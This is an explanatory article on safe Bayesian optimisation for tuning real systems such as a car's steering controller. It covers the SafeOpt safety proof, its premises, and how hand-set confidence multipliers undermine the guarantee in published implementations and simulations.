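# Do the safety guarantees of safe Bayesian optimisation hold on real systems?

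## What safe Bayesian optimisation does and what kinds of safety it can promise

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for tuning a real system by experiment without trying dangerous settings along the way. It suits a common engineering situation in which a machine has a few adjustable settings, no usable formula links them to its performance, and trials are so expensive that the budget covers only a few dozen. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. The safe version also requires every setting it tests, not only the one it finally recommends, to satisfy the system's safety constraints. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem in this form and proposed SafeOpt, the algorithm from which most later methods descend. Researchers have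 since applied SafeOpt and its relatives to quadrotors, legged robots, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation.

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra. The controller has three free parameters, and each test meant setting them and driving a lap of a closed course, at about 55 km/h on the straights. The score depended on how closely the car followed its planned line. The first safety constraint required the car to stay within 2 metres of that line, which kept it on the track. The second required its turning rate to stay below 0.2 radians per second after a simulated 1-metre sideways error on the longest straight, because some settings that corner well make the car oscillate when it drives straight.

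Nobody knows in advance exactly which parameter values break these limits, and an optimiser with no safety rule finds out by trying them. In *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025), ordinary Bayesian optimisation tuned the gains of a path-following controller. Unstable behaviour was still frequent in trials 17 to 24, and the best setting came at trial 31. On a test track, unlike in a simulator, each unstable trial could wreck a car.

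### The model behind the search

To judge a setting before testing it, the method needs a prediction of the result and a measure of how far off that prediction may be. A Gaussian process provides both, as a predicted value and a standard deviation for each untested setting. The standard deviation is small near measured settings and large far from them.

How quickly it grows depends on the kernel, the part of the model that determines how similar the outputs of two settings should be, given the distance between them. The kernel's length scale sets the distance over which that similarity fades. A long length scale means assuming that the system responds gently to changes, so the model can use one lap to predict the results of a wide range of settings.

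The arithmetic for a single measurement is short enough to show. Let the quantity of interest be the car's safety margin, 2 metres minus the largest deviation on the lap, and suppose the first lap gives a margin of 1.5 metres. Let the model start from a prediction of zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and let the measurement noise have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If ρ is the kernel's similarity between the tested setting and a new one, then at the new setting:

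- prediction = 1.5ρ / 1.01
- standard deviation = √(1 − ρ² / 1.01)

The widely used squared exponential kernel gives ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the length scale. If we rescale the parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set ℓ = 0.2, the predicted margin is 1.31 metres (standard deviation 0.48) at a setting 0.1 away and 0.90 metres (standard deviation 0.80) at a setting 0.2 away.

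SafeOpt-type methods test a setting only if its modelled worst case is within the safety limit. The worst case is the prediction minus β standard deviations. The safety proof gives a formula for β, the confidence multiplier, but this example uses β = 2. The nearer setting has a worst case of +0.35 metres, so it counts as safe. The farther setting has a worst case of −0.69 metres, so the method will not test it yet, even though the model's prediction for the car is almost a metre inside the limit.

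Doubling the length scale to 0.4 raises the worst case of the farther setting to +0.35 metres, so the method may test it on the next lap. The safety decision changed because an assumption about the car changed, even though the car itself did not. Much of the dispute over these methods is about this dependence on assumptions.

### One cycle of SafeOpt

SafeOpt begins with a safety threshold h and a seed set, a few settings the user already knows are safe. For the car, the seed is a conservative controller that works but tracks poorly.

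Each cycle starts by computing the safe set. The original rule uses the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which the measured quantity can change as the setting changes. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is the modelled worst case at x and d the distance between the two. In the example above, the worst case at the tested setting itself is about 1.29 metres. With L = 10, the value that Menn and colleagues used for this constraint when they tuned all three parameters on the car, safety extends about 0.13 units in each direction. Sui and colleagues also noted a simpler rule, which drops the Lipschitz constant and admits any setting whose own worst case clears the threshold. That is the rule in the worked example, and roboticists have favoured it.

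SafeOpt then identifies two groups of settings within the safe set. Potential maximisers could still be the best setting, because their modelled best case is at least as high as the highest worst case in the safe set. Potential expanders could enlarge the safe set, because the most favourable measurement the model allows there would qualify at least one new setting as safe. Across both groups, SafeOpt tests the setting with the widest gap between best and worst case, adds the result to the model, and repeats the process.

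Testing expanders helps SafeOpt find better settings. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the most promising setting inside the safe set, running both on 100 random functions from 100 starting points each. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck on a mediocre answer because it skipped poorly performing settings near the edge from which the safe set could have grown. Both rules very rarely tested anything below the threshold, whereas an optimiser without a safety rule did so regularly. However, the functions came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithm assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how SafeOpt performs when its model is wrong.

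Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, report that a typical run begins with almost pure exploration, since the most uncertain safe settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set. Later the algorithm alternates between expanding the safe set and refining its estimate of the best setting. In the theoretical version, the confidence intervals can only narrow, so a setting once classed as safe stays in the safe set even if later measurements lower the model's prediction for it. Berkenkamp and colleagues relax this rule in the version they use in practice.

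SafeOpt looks for the best setting it can reach from the seed set through a chain of certified steps, so it will miss an excellent setting on the far side of a dangerous region. In the theorem of Sui and colleagues, the user picks a failure probability δ. If the premises hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ no test in the entire run falls below the threshold, and after a finite number of tests the recommended setting is within a chosen tolerance of the best reachable one.

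Most later variants keep this cycle and alter one part of it. SafeOpt-MC, from Berkenkamp and colleagues, models several constraints separately from the performance score, as the car needs, and admits a setting only if every constraint's worst case clears its threshold. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) splits the search into two stages, first enlarging the safe set and then optimising inside it. SafeOpt is harder to use with many parameters because it searches a finite grid of settings. At 50 values per parameter, two parameters give 2,500 grid points and ten give roughly 10¹⁷. Kirschner and colleagues avoid this problem by searching along one-dimensional lines, a method that *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) counts among the main relatives of SafeOpt. *GoSafe* (2021) extends the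 search to safe regions that are not connected to the seed set, using a backup controller that takes over when a trial goes wrong.

### Problems that look similar

Several other kinds of optimisation also handle constraints, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. In constrained Bayesian optimisation, only the final answer has to be feasible. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that such methods explicitly allow violations during the search. This is sensible when the trials run in simulation, or when a violation only means that a controller overshoots its target.

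Methods with a failure budget lie between the two. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022) defines the budget as the maximum number of unsafe tests, from zero up to a small integer, and the run ends when it reaches that number. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024) gives the example of a laboratory with several identical robots, which can set the budget to the number of robots it has, since an unsafe test can break one. Medical applications usually have a budget of zero.

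Other methods are designed to be cautious, which means they try to avoid violations but accept some in order to progress faster. Fiedler and colleagues point out that SafeOpt-type methods are a poor choice if a robot's crash does no damage and only spoils a trial. An optimiser that tolerates a few crashes can explore more aggressively and may end with a better controller. SafeOpt's slower progress is justified only where a single violation would have very serious consequences.

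### Four kinds of promise

Methods designed to keep every test safe differ considerably in how strong a guarantee they give. The table describes four kinds of guarantee, using a tuning run of 50 laps as the example.

| Promise | What follows if the premises hold | What it allows over 50 laps |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic guarantee | No violation can occur | No lap leaves the track |
| High-probability guarantee, at 99% | A whole run is free of violations with at least 99% probability | At most a 1% chance that any lap leaves the track |
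| Violation-rate guarantee, at 10% | The share of tests that violate a constraint stays below 10% | Up to four laps may leave the track |
| None (cautious behaviour) | No valid proof covers this system | No limit, though violations may be rare |

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods into three safety levels. At Level III, every constraint holds at every time step. At Level II, each constraint holds with at least a chosen probability. At Level I, the method only encourages safety, for instance by adding a penalty for violations to the score. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar division for machines that learn by trial and error, calling the levels hard, probabilistic and soft.

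Level II, as Brunke and colleagues define it, applies the probability to each constraint separately, while SafeOpt's theorem covers every test in the run jointly. If each of 50 laps is safe with probability 99%, and the laps are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. An engineer who assumes the 99% applies to the whole run would underestimate the chance of at least one unsafe lap by a factor of about forty.

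This scheme has no separate level for the violation-rate guarantee. The closest match is a Level I method that caps the expected total of violations over a trajectory. Such a cap may be enough for a recommender system that occasionally suggests a disliked film, but it is nearly useless for a car near a wall.

The survey by Brunke and colleagues lists SafeOpt, SafeOpt-MC, StageOpt and GoSafe among methods that encourage safety. SafeOpt's theorem would put it in a stronger category, but the placement seems about right for the software that people run. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no earlier implementation that used the confidence multiplier the theory prescribes. The implementations they know of all replaced it with a constant, usually two, so the guarantee no longer holds. Stenger and colleagues agree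 that such constants often invalidate the guarantee but add that the resulting cautious behaviour may still be useful.

Papers on safe Bayesian optimisation and related methods use the word "hard" in different ways. Fiedler and colleagues recommend SafeOpt-type methods for "hard" safety requirements and explain the word as "avoiding any safety constraint violation (with high probability)". In the survey by Brunke and colleagues, a hard constraint is one that holds without exception. "Hard" may therefore describe either how badly the user wants to avoid a violation or what the method guarantees, and readers can tell which only from the theorem.

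All of these guarantees are conditional, so a stronger one does not make a method safer in use. Menn and colleagues prove a deterministic guarantee for their car-tuning algorithm, assuming they know a valid Lipschitz constant and a valid bound on the measurement noise. They took the Lipschitz constant for the real car from expert knowledge and simulation. If the true margin can change faster than that constant allows, the car can leave the track even though the theorem is correct. A 99% guarantee whose assumptions an engineer can check may well be more useful than a deterministic one based on a guess.

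The mathematics of SafeOpt is not disputed, but it is an open question whether its assumptions hold for a particular accelerator, car or patient, and how much protection the search still gives when they are false or when nobody can tell.

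## How the safety proof works and what it assumes

The safety proof has a hard part about the statistical model and an easy part about the search. The hard part shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true safety margin lies within β standard deviations of the model's prediction, at every setting and after every test. If f(x) is the true value at setting x, and μₜ(x) and σₜ(x) are the prediction and standard deviation after t tests, then

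|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for all x and all t.

The easy part of the proof shows that the search never tests an unsafe setting as long as the true function stays inside this confidence band. This explains why the band must meet such strict requirements.

### From a valid band to a safe run

The rule that roboticists favour admits a setting only if its modelled worst case, μₜ(x) − βₜσₜ(x), is at or above the threshold h. If the band holds, the true value cannot be lower than this worst case, so every admitted setting is safe. The algorithm tests only admitted settings and the seed settings, which are safe by assumption.

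The original rule of Sui and colleagues also uses the Lipschitz constant L, and its proof goes by induction:

1. Before the first test, the safe set is the seed set, which contains only safe settings.
2. Suppose the safe set contains only safe settings after some number of tests. A new setting x′ can join only if some x already in the set has a worst case ℓ(x) with ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. The band guarantees f(x) ≥ ℓ(x). Between x and x′ the function can fall by at most L · d(x, x′). So f(x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, and x′ is safe.
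4. The enlarged set again contains only safe settings, and the next test comes from it. The same argument then applies after every later test.

The confidence band has to hold at all settings at once because the algorithm uses past results to decide where to test. Among thousands of candidates, the settings whose safety margin the model overestimates are the most likely to be wrongly included in the safe set. An interval that is right 95% of the time at one setting chosen in advance does not protect against this selection.

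The band fails with probability at most δ. If it fails, the theorem does not limit the number or severity of violations. There may be none, since the band can fail at a setting the algorithm never tests.

### Why the band holds

A prediction can be wrong because the model has to estimate values between the tested settings and because measurement noise shifts those estimates. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, bound the two errors separately and add the bounds, so the formula for β is a sum.

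The guessing error depends on how complex the true function is relative to the kernel. Every kernel defines a family of functions, namely weighted sums of bumps, where each bump is the kernel's similarity curve centred on some setting, together with the limits of such sums. Mathematicians call this family a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The RKHS norm ‖f‖ of a sum with weights α₁, α₂, … and centres x₁, x₂, … satisfies

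‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where k is the kernel. A single bump of height 1 has norm 1, and steep changes cost more. With a squared exponential kernel of unit variance and length scale 0.2, a function that drops from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.2 has a norm of at least 2.3. If it drops that far over 0.1, the norm is at least 4.1, and over 0.05 at least 8.1. An upper bound B on the norm therefore limits how abruptly a comfortable margin can turn into a violation. Given such a bound, the guessing error at x is at most B · σₜ(x).

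For the noise error, let ε be the list of noise values in the measurements so far, K the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings, I the identity matrix, and λ the noise variance that the model assumes. The accumulated effect of the noise is a single number N, with

N² = εᵀ K (K + λI)⁻¹ ε,

and the noise error at x is at most N · σₜ(x) / √λ. It remains to show that N stays small for the entire run, even though the algorithm chooses each setting in the light of earlier noise.

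Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, give a compact proof of this. From the noise they build the quantity

M = exp(N² / 2R²) / √det(I + K/λ),

where R measures the size of the real noise. M starts at 1, is never negative and does not rise on average, whichever settings the algorithm picks. It behaves like the fortune of a gambler in a game that is fair or worse. Ville's inequality states that a gambler who starts such a game with 1 euro has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100. In the same way, M has at most probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. As long as it stays below that level,

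N < R √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The guarantee holds however many tests are run, so the user does not have to fix the number in advance and can stop early or carry on.

### Two formulas for β

Adding the two errors gives a multiplier that a computer can evaluate directly:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

This form follows from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which, as Whitehouse and colleagues remark, the literature on kernel methods had largely overlooked. Fiedler and colleagues put it into SafeOpt in 2024. The formula that most analyses of SafeOpt-type methods cite comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan:

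βₜ = B + R · √(2(γₜ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The terms have the following meanings:

- B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the true function. It enters β directly, so adding 1 to B adds 1 to β.
- R bounds the noise. The noise must have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R, a property called sub-Gaussian. Noise that always lies between −R and R also qualifies. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives inequalities of the same type for some heavier-tailed noise.
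- λ is the noise variance in the model. It need not equal the real noise variance, but the formula must use the same λ as the model.
- ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) measures how much the tests so far could have taught the model. With λ = 0.01 and a kernel of unit variance, two tests at the same setting give 5.3, while two tests so far apart that the kernel treats them as unrelated give 9.2.
- γₜ, the maximum information gain, is half the largest value that this logarithm could take for any choice of t settings. It replaces the tests the algorithm actually made with the most informative ones it could have made.
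- δ is the failure probability the user accepts.

The main idea of *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) was to calculate the band from the actual tests instead of the worst case. A controller or optimiser needs the band only after the data have arrived, so the band doesn't have to allow for the most informative tests possible. An older formula was far more cautious than even the worst-case version. Chowdhury and Gopalan quote it from GP-UCB, an optimiser without safety constraints, and the original SafeOpt analysis relied on the same bound. For one test, with B = 1, noise bounded by 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the older formula gives a multiplier of about 320, compared with 4.7 from the directly computable form.

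Using one paper's formula for the multiplier β with another paper's model can make the confidence band too narrow. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove their formula for λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of tests, but engineers usually set λ to the real noise variance, which is often much smaller. For example, if the true function is zero everywhere (so B = 0), the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, their formula gives β ≈ 0.40 after one test, whereas the correct value is 3.72. With β ≈ 0.40, the band misses the true value at the tested setting about 69% of the time.

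Berkenkamp and colleagues state a variant with 4R in place of R√2. They also omit the division by √λ, although their model uses the real noise variance. In this example the multiplier is about 1.1, and the band fails about a quarter of the time. Their notation is also easy to misread because they write the multiplier as β^(1/2), so a β of 4 means two standard deviations.

### What δ covers

The probability in the theorem refers only to measurement noise. The true function is fixed, and the probability describes how often noise would cause the method to fail if the same run were repeated many times on the same system. Fiedler and colleagues stressed in 2021 that this differs from the usual reading of a Gaussian process, in which the function itself is random and a two-standard-deviation interval has a 95% chance of containing its value. That reading averages over possible systems, while an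 engineer has only one. The theorem's guarantee holds for every function that meets its assumptions. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an adversary could even choose the function, provided its norm stays within the bound.

δ does not include the chance that B is too small, that the kernel is wrong or that the seed is unsafe. If an engineer sets δ to one in a million but is only 90% sure that B is large enough, the real risk could be much higher than one in a million.

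Each δ bounds the chance of a violation in a single run. A manufacturer who tunes 20 cars separately at δ = 0.01 can only bound the chance of a violation somewhere in the fleet by 20%. To get 1% for the fleet, the manufacturer would set δ = 0.0005 for each car. β grows slowly as δ shrinks, because δ appears inside a logarithm and a square root. With one test, R = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the noise part of β rises from 3.72 to 4.45. Even δ = 0.000001 raises it only to 5.68. Allowing for a rougher function increases β much more, since raising B by 2 always raises β by 2.

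Several constraints need a similar adjustment. In the steering example, a lap is safe only if it meets both constraints. If each constraint has its own model and its own 99% guarantee, the whole run has a guarantee of only 98%. Splitting δ so that each model uses 0.005 restores the 99% guarantee, but raises the noise part of β from 3.72 to 3.90. The split is valid even if the constraints tend to fail together. The performance score needs no share of δ for safety, because its band affects only which safe settings the algorithm prefers.

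Berkenkamp and colleagues instead treat the score and all the constraints as one function with an extra input that selects the output. A single δ then covers the score and all the constraints together. However, the information term is larger, because every trial produces several measurements, and the proof needs a norm bound for the combined function. If the score and two constraints each have norm 3 and the model treats them as unrelated, the combined norm is √27, or about 5.2, whereas separate models would each keep B = 3.

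### A worked example

Let the threshold be 0, and let the model use a squared exponential kernel with unit variance, length scale 0.2 and noise variance 0.01. The only measurement so far is a value of 1 at x = 0. By the same arithmetic as in the steering example, a setting at distance d, with similarity ρ = exp(−d² / 0.08), passes the lower-bound rule if

ρ/1.01 − β √(1 − ρ²/1.01) ≥ 0.

Solving for d gives the safe radius, the distance from the tested setting within which the method may test next:

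radius = 0.2 · √ln(0.9901 + 0.9803/β²).

| β | Worst case at x = 0 | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.79 | 0.092 |
| 5 | +0.49 | 0.034 |
| 10 | −0.005 | none |

At β = 10 no setting passes, not even the tested one, which stays in the safe set only because the user put it in the seed set. Repeating the measurement helps a little, but if β stays at 10, the radius never exceeds 0.020, however many times the test at x = 0 returns 1. On a grid of 50 values between 0 and 1, neighbouring settings are slightly more than 0.020 apart, so the search would never leave its starting point.

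If the real noise has R = 0.1 and the user chooses δ = 0.01, the theorem gives β = B + 3.72. The next table shows the resulting safe radius for several norm bounds, under both rules. The Lipschitz rule needs no extra guess in this case because, as Chowdhury and Gopalan point out, a bound on the norm implies a bound on the slope. For this kernel, L = B/0.2 is always valid.

| Norm bound B | β | Radius, lower bound only | Radius, Lipschitz rule |
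|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.72 | 0.037 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 5.72 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 8.72 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 10.72 | none | none |

The Lipschitz rule accepts more distant settings than the lower-bound rule when the function is smooth, and the reverse is true when it is rough. Both rules depend on the same band, so a user with a valid B could apply both and accept any setting that passes either one.

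Most users don't know B, so they can't derive L from it. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant L because it is hard to specify, and a wrong value makes the search either too restrictive or unsafe. They also found the kernel, which already encodes smoothness, more intuitive to choose. They prove that the lower-bound rule keeps the safety guarantee, but not that it explores everything that can be reached safely.

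The first table includes β = 2, a common hand-set value, but the formula cannot produce it in this example because the noise part alone is at least √(ln 101), or 2.15, for any δ below 1. The β = 2 safe set extends 0.092 from x = 0, and every setting in it is safe if the true value at x = 0 is exactly 1 and the norm is below about 2.3. But some functions of norm 4 also equal 1 at x = 0 and fall below zero just beyond 0.051. At 0.092, such a function can be as low as −0.79.

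For norm 4, the theorem gives β = 7.72 and a radius of 0.016, about a third of the distance that is actually safe for every function of that norm. Using a small β means assuming, without a guarantee, that the system is smooth. The valid β rules out much of the reachable range because it has to cover functions that may be very different from the real system.

The theorem guarantees safety from the first test, but it guarantees a near-optimal result only after a very large number of tests. For a single function with 50 reachable settings, a tolerance of 0.1 and the values from the B = 1 row above, Berkenkamp and colleagues' condition requires more than 400,000 tests, even if β and the information gain never grew beyond their values after one test. With a budget of a few dozen trials, the theorem therefore gives no assurance about the quality of the answer. SafeOpt may still find good settings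 quickly, but the evidence for that comes from experiments.

### The premises

The guarantee holds for a particular system only if all six of these premises are true:

1. **Safe starting set.** Every seed setting satisfies every constraint on the real system. The method cannot check this before its first test.

2. **A kernel that fits.** The true constraint function belongs to the RKHS of the kernel in the model, including its length scale. The user fixes the kernel before the run. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation usually re-estimates the length scale as data arrive, and Fiedler and colleagues list a bound that allows for this as an open problem. A length scale that is too short is a safer error than one that is too long, provided that B is valid for the shorter one.

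3. **A valid bound on the RKHS norm.** B is at least as large as the norm of the true function. Fiedler and colleagues know of no reliable way to derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. The original SafeOpt rule also needs a valid Lipschitz constant, which the user can either compute from B or justify separately.

4. **A correct noise model.** Whatever has happened earlier in the run, the noise in the next measurement has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian, with a constant no larger than the R in the formula. A sensor with a constant offset breaks this premise, however precise its readings are.

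5. **An unchanging system.** The same function f applies to every test. If the machine warms up, wears or carries a different load, earlier measurements describe a system that no longer exists.

6. **β computed as the theorem prescribes.** The user recomputes β after every test, with the same kernel and λ as the model and with δ divided among the constraints if they have separate models. A constant that is at least as large as the prescribed value throughout the run would also do, but showing that it is large enough again requires B and R.

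## What happens when the confidence multiplier is set by hand

The sixth premise, that β follows the theorem's formula, depends on the person who writes the software. Published implementations openly break it by fixing β at 2, 3 or 4 before the first test and leaving it there regardless of the noise, the kernel or the number of tests.

### The constants in use

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to tune a robot's controller with SafeOpt. They describe the method as optimising parameters "while guaranteeing safety", but they introduce the multiplier in one sentence, as an example: in their experiments β is 2. Later groups made similar choices, which Fiedler and colleagues and Stenger and colleagues list between them:

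- β = 2: Turchetta and colleagues (2016), Wischnewski and colleagues (2019), König and colleagues (2021) on a rotational drive, and Berkenkamp and colleagues again in the paper on SafeOpt-MC.
- β = 3: Helwa and colleagues (2019), Dörschel and colleagues (2021), and *GoSafe*.
- β = 4: Sukhija and colleagues (2023), who extended *GoSafe* to problems with more parameters.

The original SafeOpt paper, by Sui and colleagues, does not report the exact settings used. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the paper's description that Sui and colleagues also used some rule of thumb.

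*GoSafe* uses the same formula for β as Berkenkamp and colleagues in its safety theorem, but sets β to 3 in its experiment, where a rotating arm has to balance a pendulum. Since the formula never gives less than B, a value of 3 could satisfy it only if the norm were below 3.

The three constants imply very different risks. If the system really were a random draw from the Gaussian process, the true value at one setting chosen in advance would lie below the modelled worst case with probability 2.3% at β = 2, 0.13% at β = 3 and 0.003% at β = 4. Thirty independent tests, each exactly at the edge of what the rule permits, would include at least one violation with probability 50%, 4% and 0.1% respectively. Tests in a real run are not independent or always at the edge, so these figures don't predict how often real runs violate the limit. Still, β = 2 is lenient even if the model is correct.

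Fiedler and colleagues suggest that engineers used constants because of two obstacles. The bound in the original SafeOpt analysis gives values in the hundreds, and its successor from Chowdhury and Gopalan contains the maximum information gain. Theorists know how fast that quantity grows for common kernels, but the growth rate doesn't give its value after 30 tests. Even a correct value may be useless in practice. In the earlier worked example, the search never left its first setting at β = 10.

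In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues removed the second obstacle with a formula that uses the actual tests. For functions of norm 2 and 50 measurements, it gave values of the multiplier β from 4.20 at δ = 0.1 to 4.88 at δ = 0.0001, which they call roughly the range of the usual constants. That comparison is too favourable because the 2021 formula leaves out a division by √λ, which they included in 2024. If their model used the true noise variance of 0.25, the division raises β at δ = 0.01 from 4.45 to about 8. The norm matters even more, since a function of norm 10 needs a β above 10 however small the noise.

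### A million data sets at β = 2

To measure how often β = 2 fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel of length scale 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements at random settings, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The model had the right kernel, length scale and noise variance, so only β was wrong. They then checked on a fine grid whether the function left the two-standard-deviation band anywhere.

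It did so in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The final journal version, published in September 2024, gives the same figures as the first preprint.

The standard deviation is larger than the average because the violation rate differs widely between functions. If every function had the same 27% chance of a violation in each data set, the counts would differ only by luck, and their standard deviation would be about 45. If some functions violated the band in every data set and the rest in none, it would be about 4,450. The observed value is close to this upper extreme, which implies that at most about a quarter of the functions had violation rates between 25% and 75%. For the rest, the band either held in most data sets or failed in most of them.

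An engineer has only one system, so the average of 27% probably describes it badly. For that system, β = 2 is more likely to be either adequate most of the time or inadequate most of the time, and the engineer can't tell which from the average.

The preprint and the journal version describe this experiment differently. In the preprint, the functions are defined and checked on the interval from −2 to 2, but measurements are taken only between 0 and 1. The journal version gives 0 to 1 throughout, with identical results. If the preprint is accurate, many of the failures may lie far from any measurement. There the model predicts 0 ± 2 in every data set, so a given function either always or never leaves the band, and the large spread would be partly an artefact. This can be checked in the public code. The SafeOpt runs that follow do not have this problem, because they count real violations at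 tested settings.

### From a broken band to a broken constraint

A function can leave its confidence band without causing a safety violation, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold 0.2 standard deviations below the function's mean, supplied a Lipschitz constant about 10% above the true steepest slope, and started each run from random safe settings. They compared SafeOpt at β = 2 with a version they call Real-β-SafeOpt, which keeps the original algorithm, including its Lipschitz rule, but recomputes β after every test from the directly computable formula. They claim no new theory for this version, but to their knowledge nobody had tested the combination before.

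On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs violated the constraint when the confidence multiplier β was set to 2 by hand. No run did when β was computed from the function's true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01. When β was computed from a norm of 2.5, which was too low, 1,338 runs violated the constraint, although a valid guarantee at δ = 0.01 would allow about 100.

They picked this function because it showed many violations. That is a fair way to refute a guarantee, which has to hold for every function that meets its premises, and with 10,000 runs chance cannot explain the result. It is a poor way to estimate how a typical run goes. The journal version adds averages over all 100 functions:

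| | β = 2 | Computed β, B = 2.5 (too low) | Computed β, B = 10 (true) | Computed β, B = 20 (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the share of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum that the recommended setting covers.

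So β = 2 fails in about one run in 25 on average, which is far less often than on the headline function but still about four times as often as δ = 0.01 allows. The table also confirms the practitioners' complaint. Almost a third of the runs never got going with the correct norm, and two thirds never did when the norm bound was doubled.

After one measurement with this noise, the standard deviation at the tested setting is about 0.1. The modelled worst case is then 0.2 below the prediction at β = 2, but 1.4 below when B = 10 and 2.4 below when B = 20. If the starting point's safety margin is smaller than this gap, the algorithm cannot certify any neighbouring setting as safe.

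The B = 2.5 column is the strongest evidence against setting β = 2. Its multiplier after one test is 6.2, three times as large, yet the final performance is the same and there are fewer than a quarter as many violations. On these functions, setting β = 2 added risk for no visible gain. The guarantee reduced performance mainly when the multiplier was raised further, to cover every function of norm 10.

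Fiedler and colleagues also tested LoSBO, a variant that uses only the Lipschitz constant and a noise bound to decide which settings are safe, and uses β = 2 only to choose among them. It had no violations and reached 90.90%. A hand-set β is dangerous in SafeOpt because SafeOpt uses it to decide what is safe, but it worked well for choosing among settings that were already safe, at least with a Lipschitz constant taken from the true function.

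### How far the simulations carry

Violations are more likely in these tests than on many machines because the function can change steeply and the safety threshold is close to its mean. A norm of 10 with a length scale of 0.14 permits slopes of up to 71, so on a grid of 50 values the margin could drop by 1.4 between neighbouring settings. Many controllers respond more gradually to changes in settings, and for them β = 2 is closer to the prescribed value. With the threshold this close to the mean, about 42% of settings would be unsafe if the function's values followed a Gaussian distribution. Fiedler and colleagues chose the threshold to make the task challenging, but an engineer who tunes well inside the limits would reach the boundary less often.

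Other features made the tests easier than reality. The kernel, length scale and noise model were correct, the starting points were safe, and the function never changed. The algorithm also knew the steepest slope to within about 10%. Fiedler and colleagues did not test the lower-bound rule that roboticists favour, so their 3.95% is not an estimate for the software on most robots, which could do better or worse.

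How researchers generate test functions can also determine whether a multiplier looks sound in a simulation study, though few readers would notice this choice. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues gave the model a length scale of 0.5 for functions whose true length scale was 0.2. When they built 50 functions as random combinations of an orthonormal basis, which tends to produce bumpy shapes, the band failed more often than permitted at δ = 0.01 for 6 of them. They found no functions that broke the band too often when they used the more common method, weighted sums of kernel bumps. The 2024 tests of β = 2 used the basis method.

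### Wrong inputs to the right formula

Real-β-SafeOpt had no violations when its inputs were correct. The run with B = 2.5 is one example of what happens when an input is wrong, and Fiedler and colleagues give others. They generated functions from a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the squared exponential, and gave the algorithm a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but for the worst function they report violations in only 943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43%. The average across functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst one, so at least one figure is wrong. If either is right, the worst function violated its constraint in at least 9% of runs, although δ was 1%.

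A length scale five times too short slowed the search. With the right length scale, using a squared exponential kernel for Matérn functions made little difference to performance.

Widening the confidence band can allow for a wrong kernel, but it can also make the band too wide to be useful. The version that Fiedler and colleagues proved in 2021 contained every test function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95. Functions of norm 2 under this kernel always stay between −2 and 2, so a band that wide doesn't narrow down the function's values.

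### Safe search or cautious search

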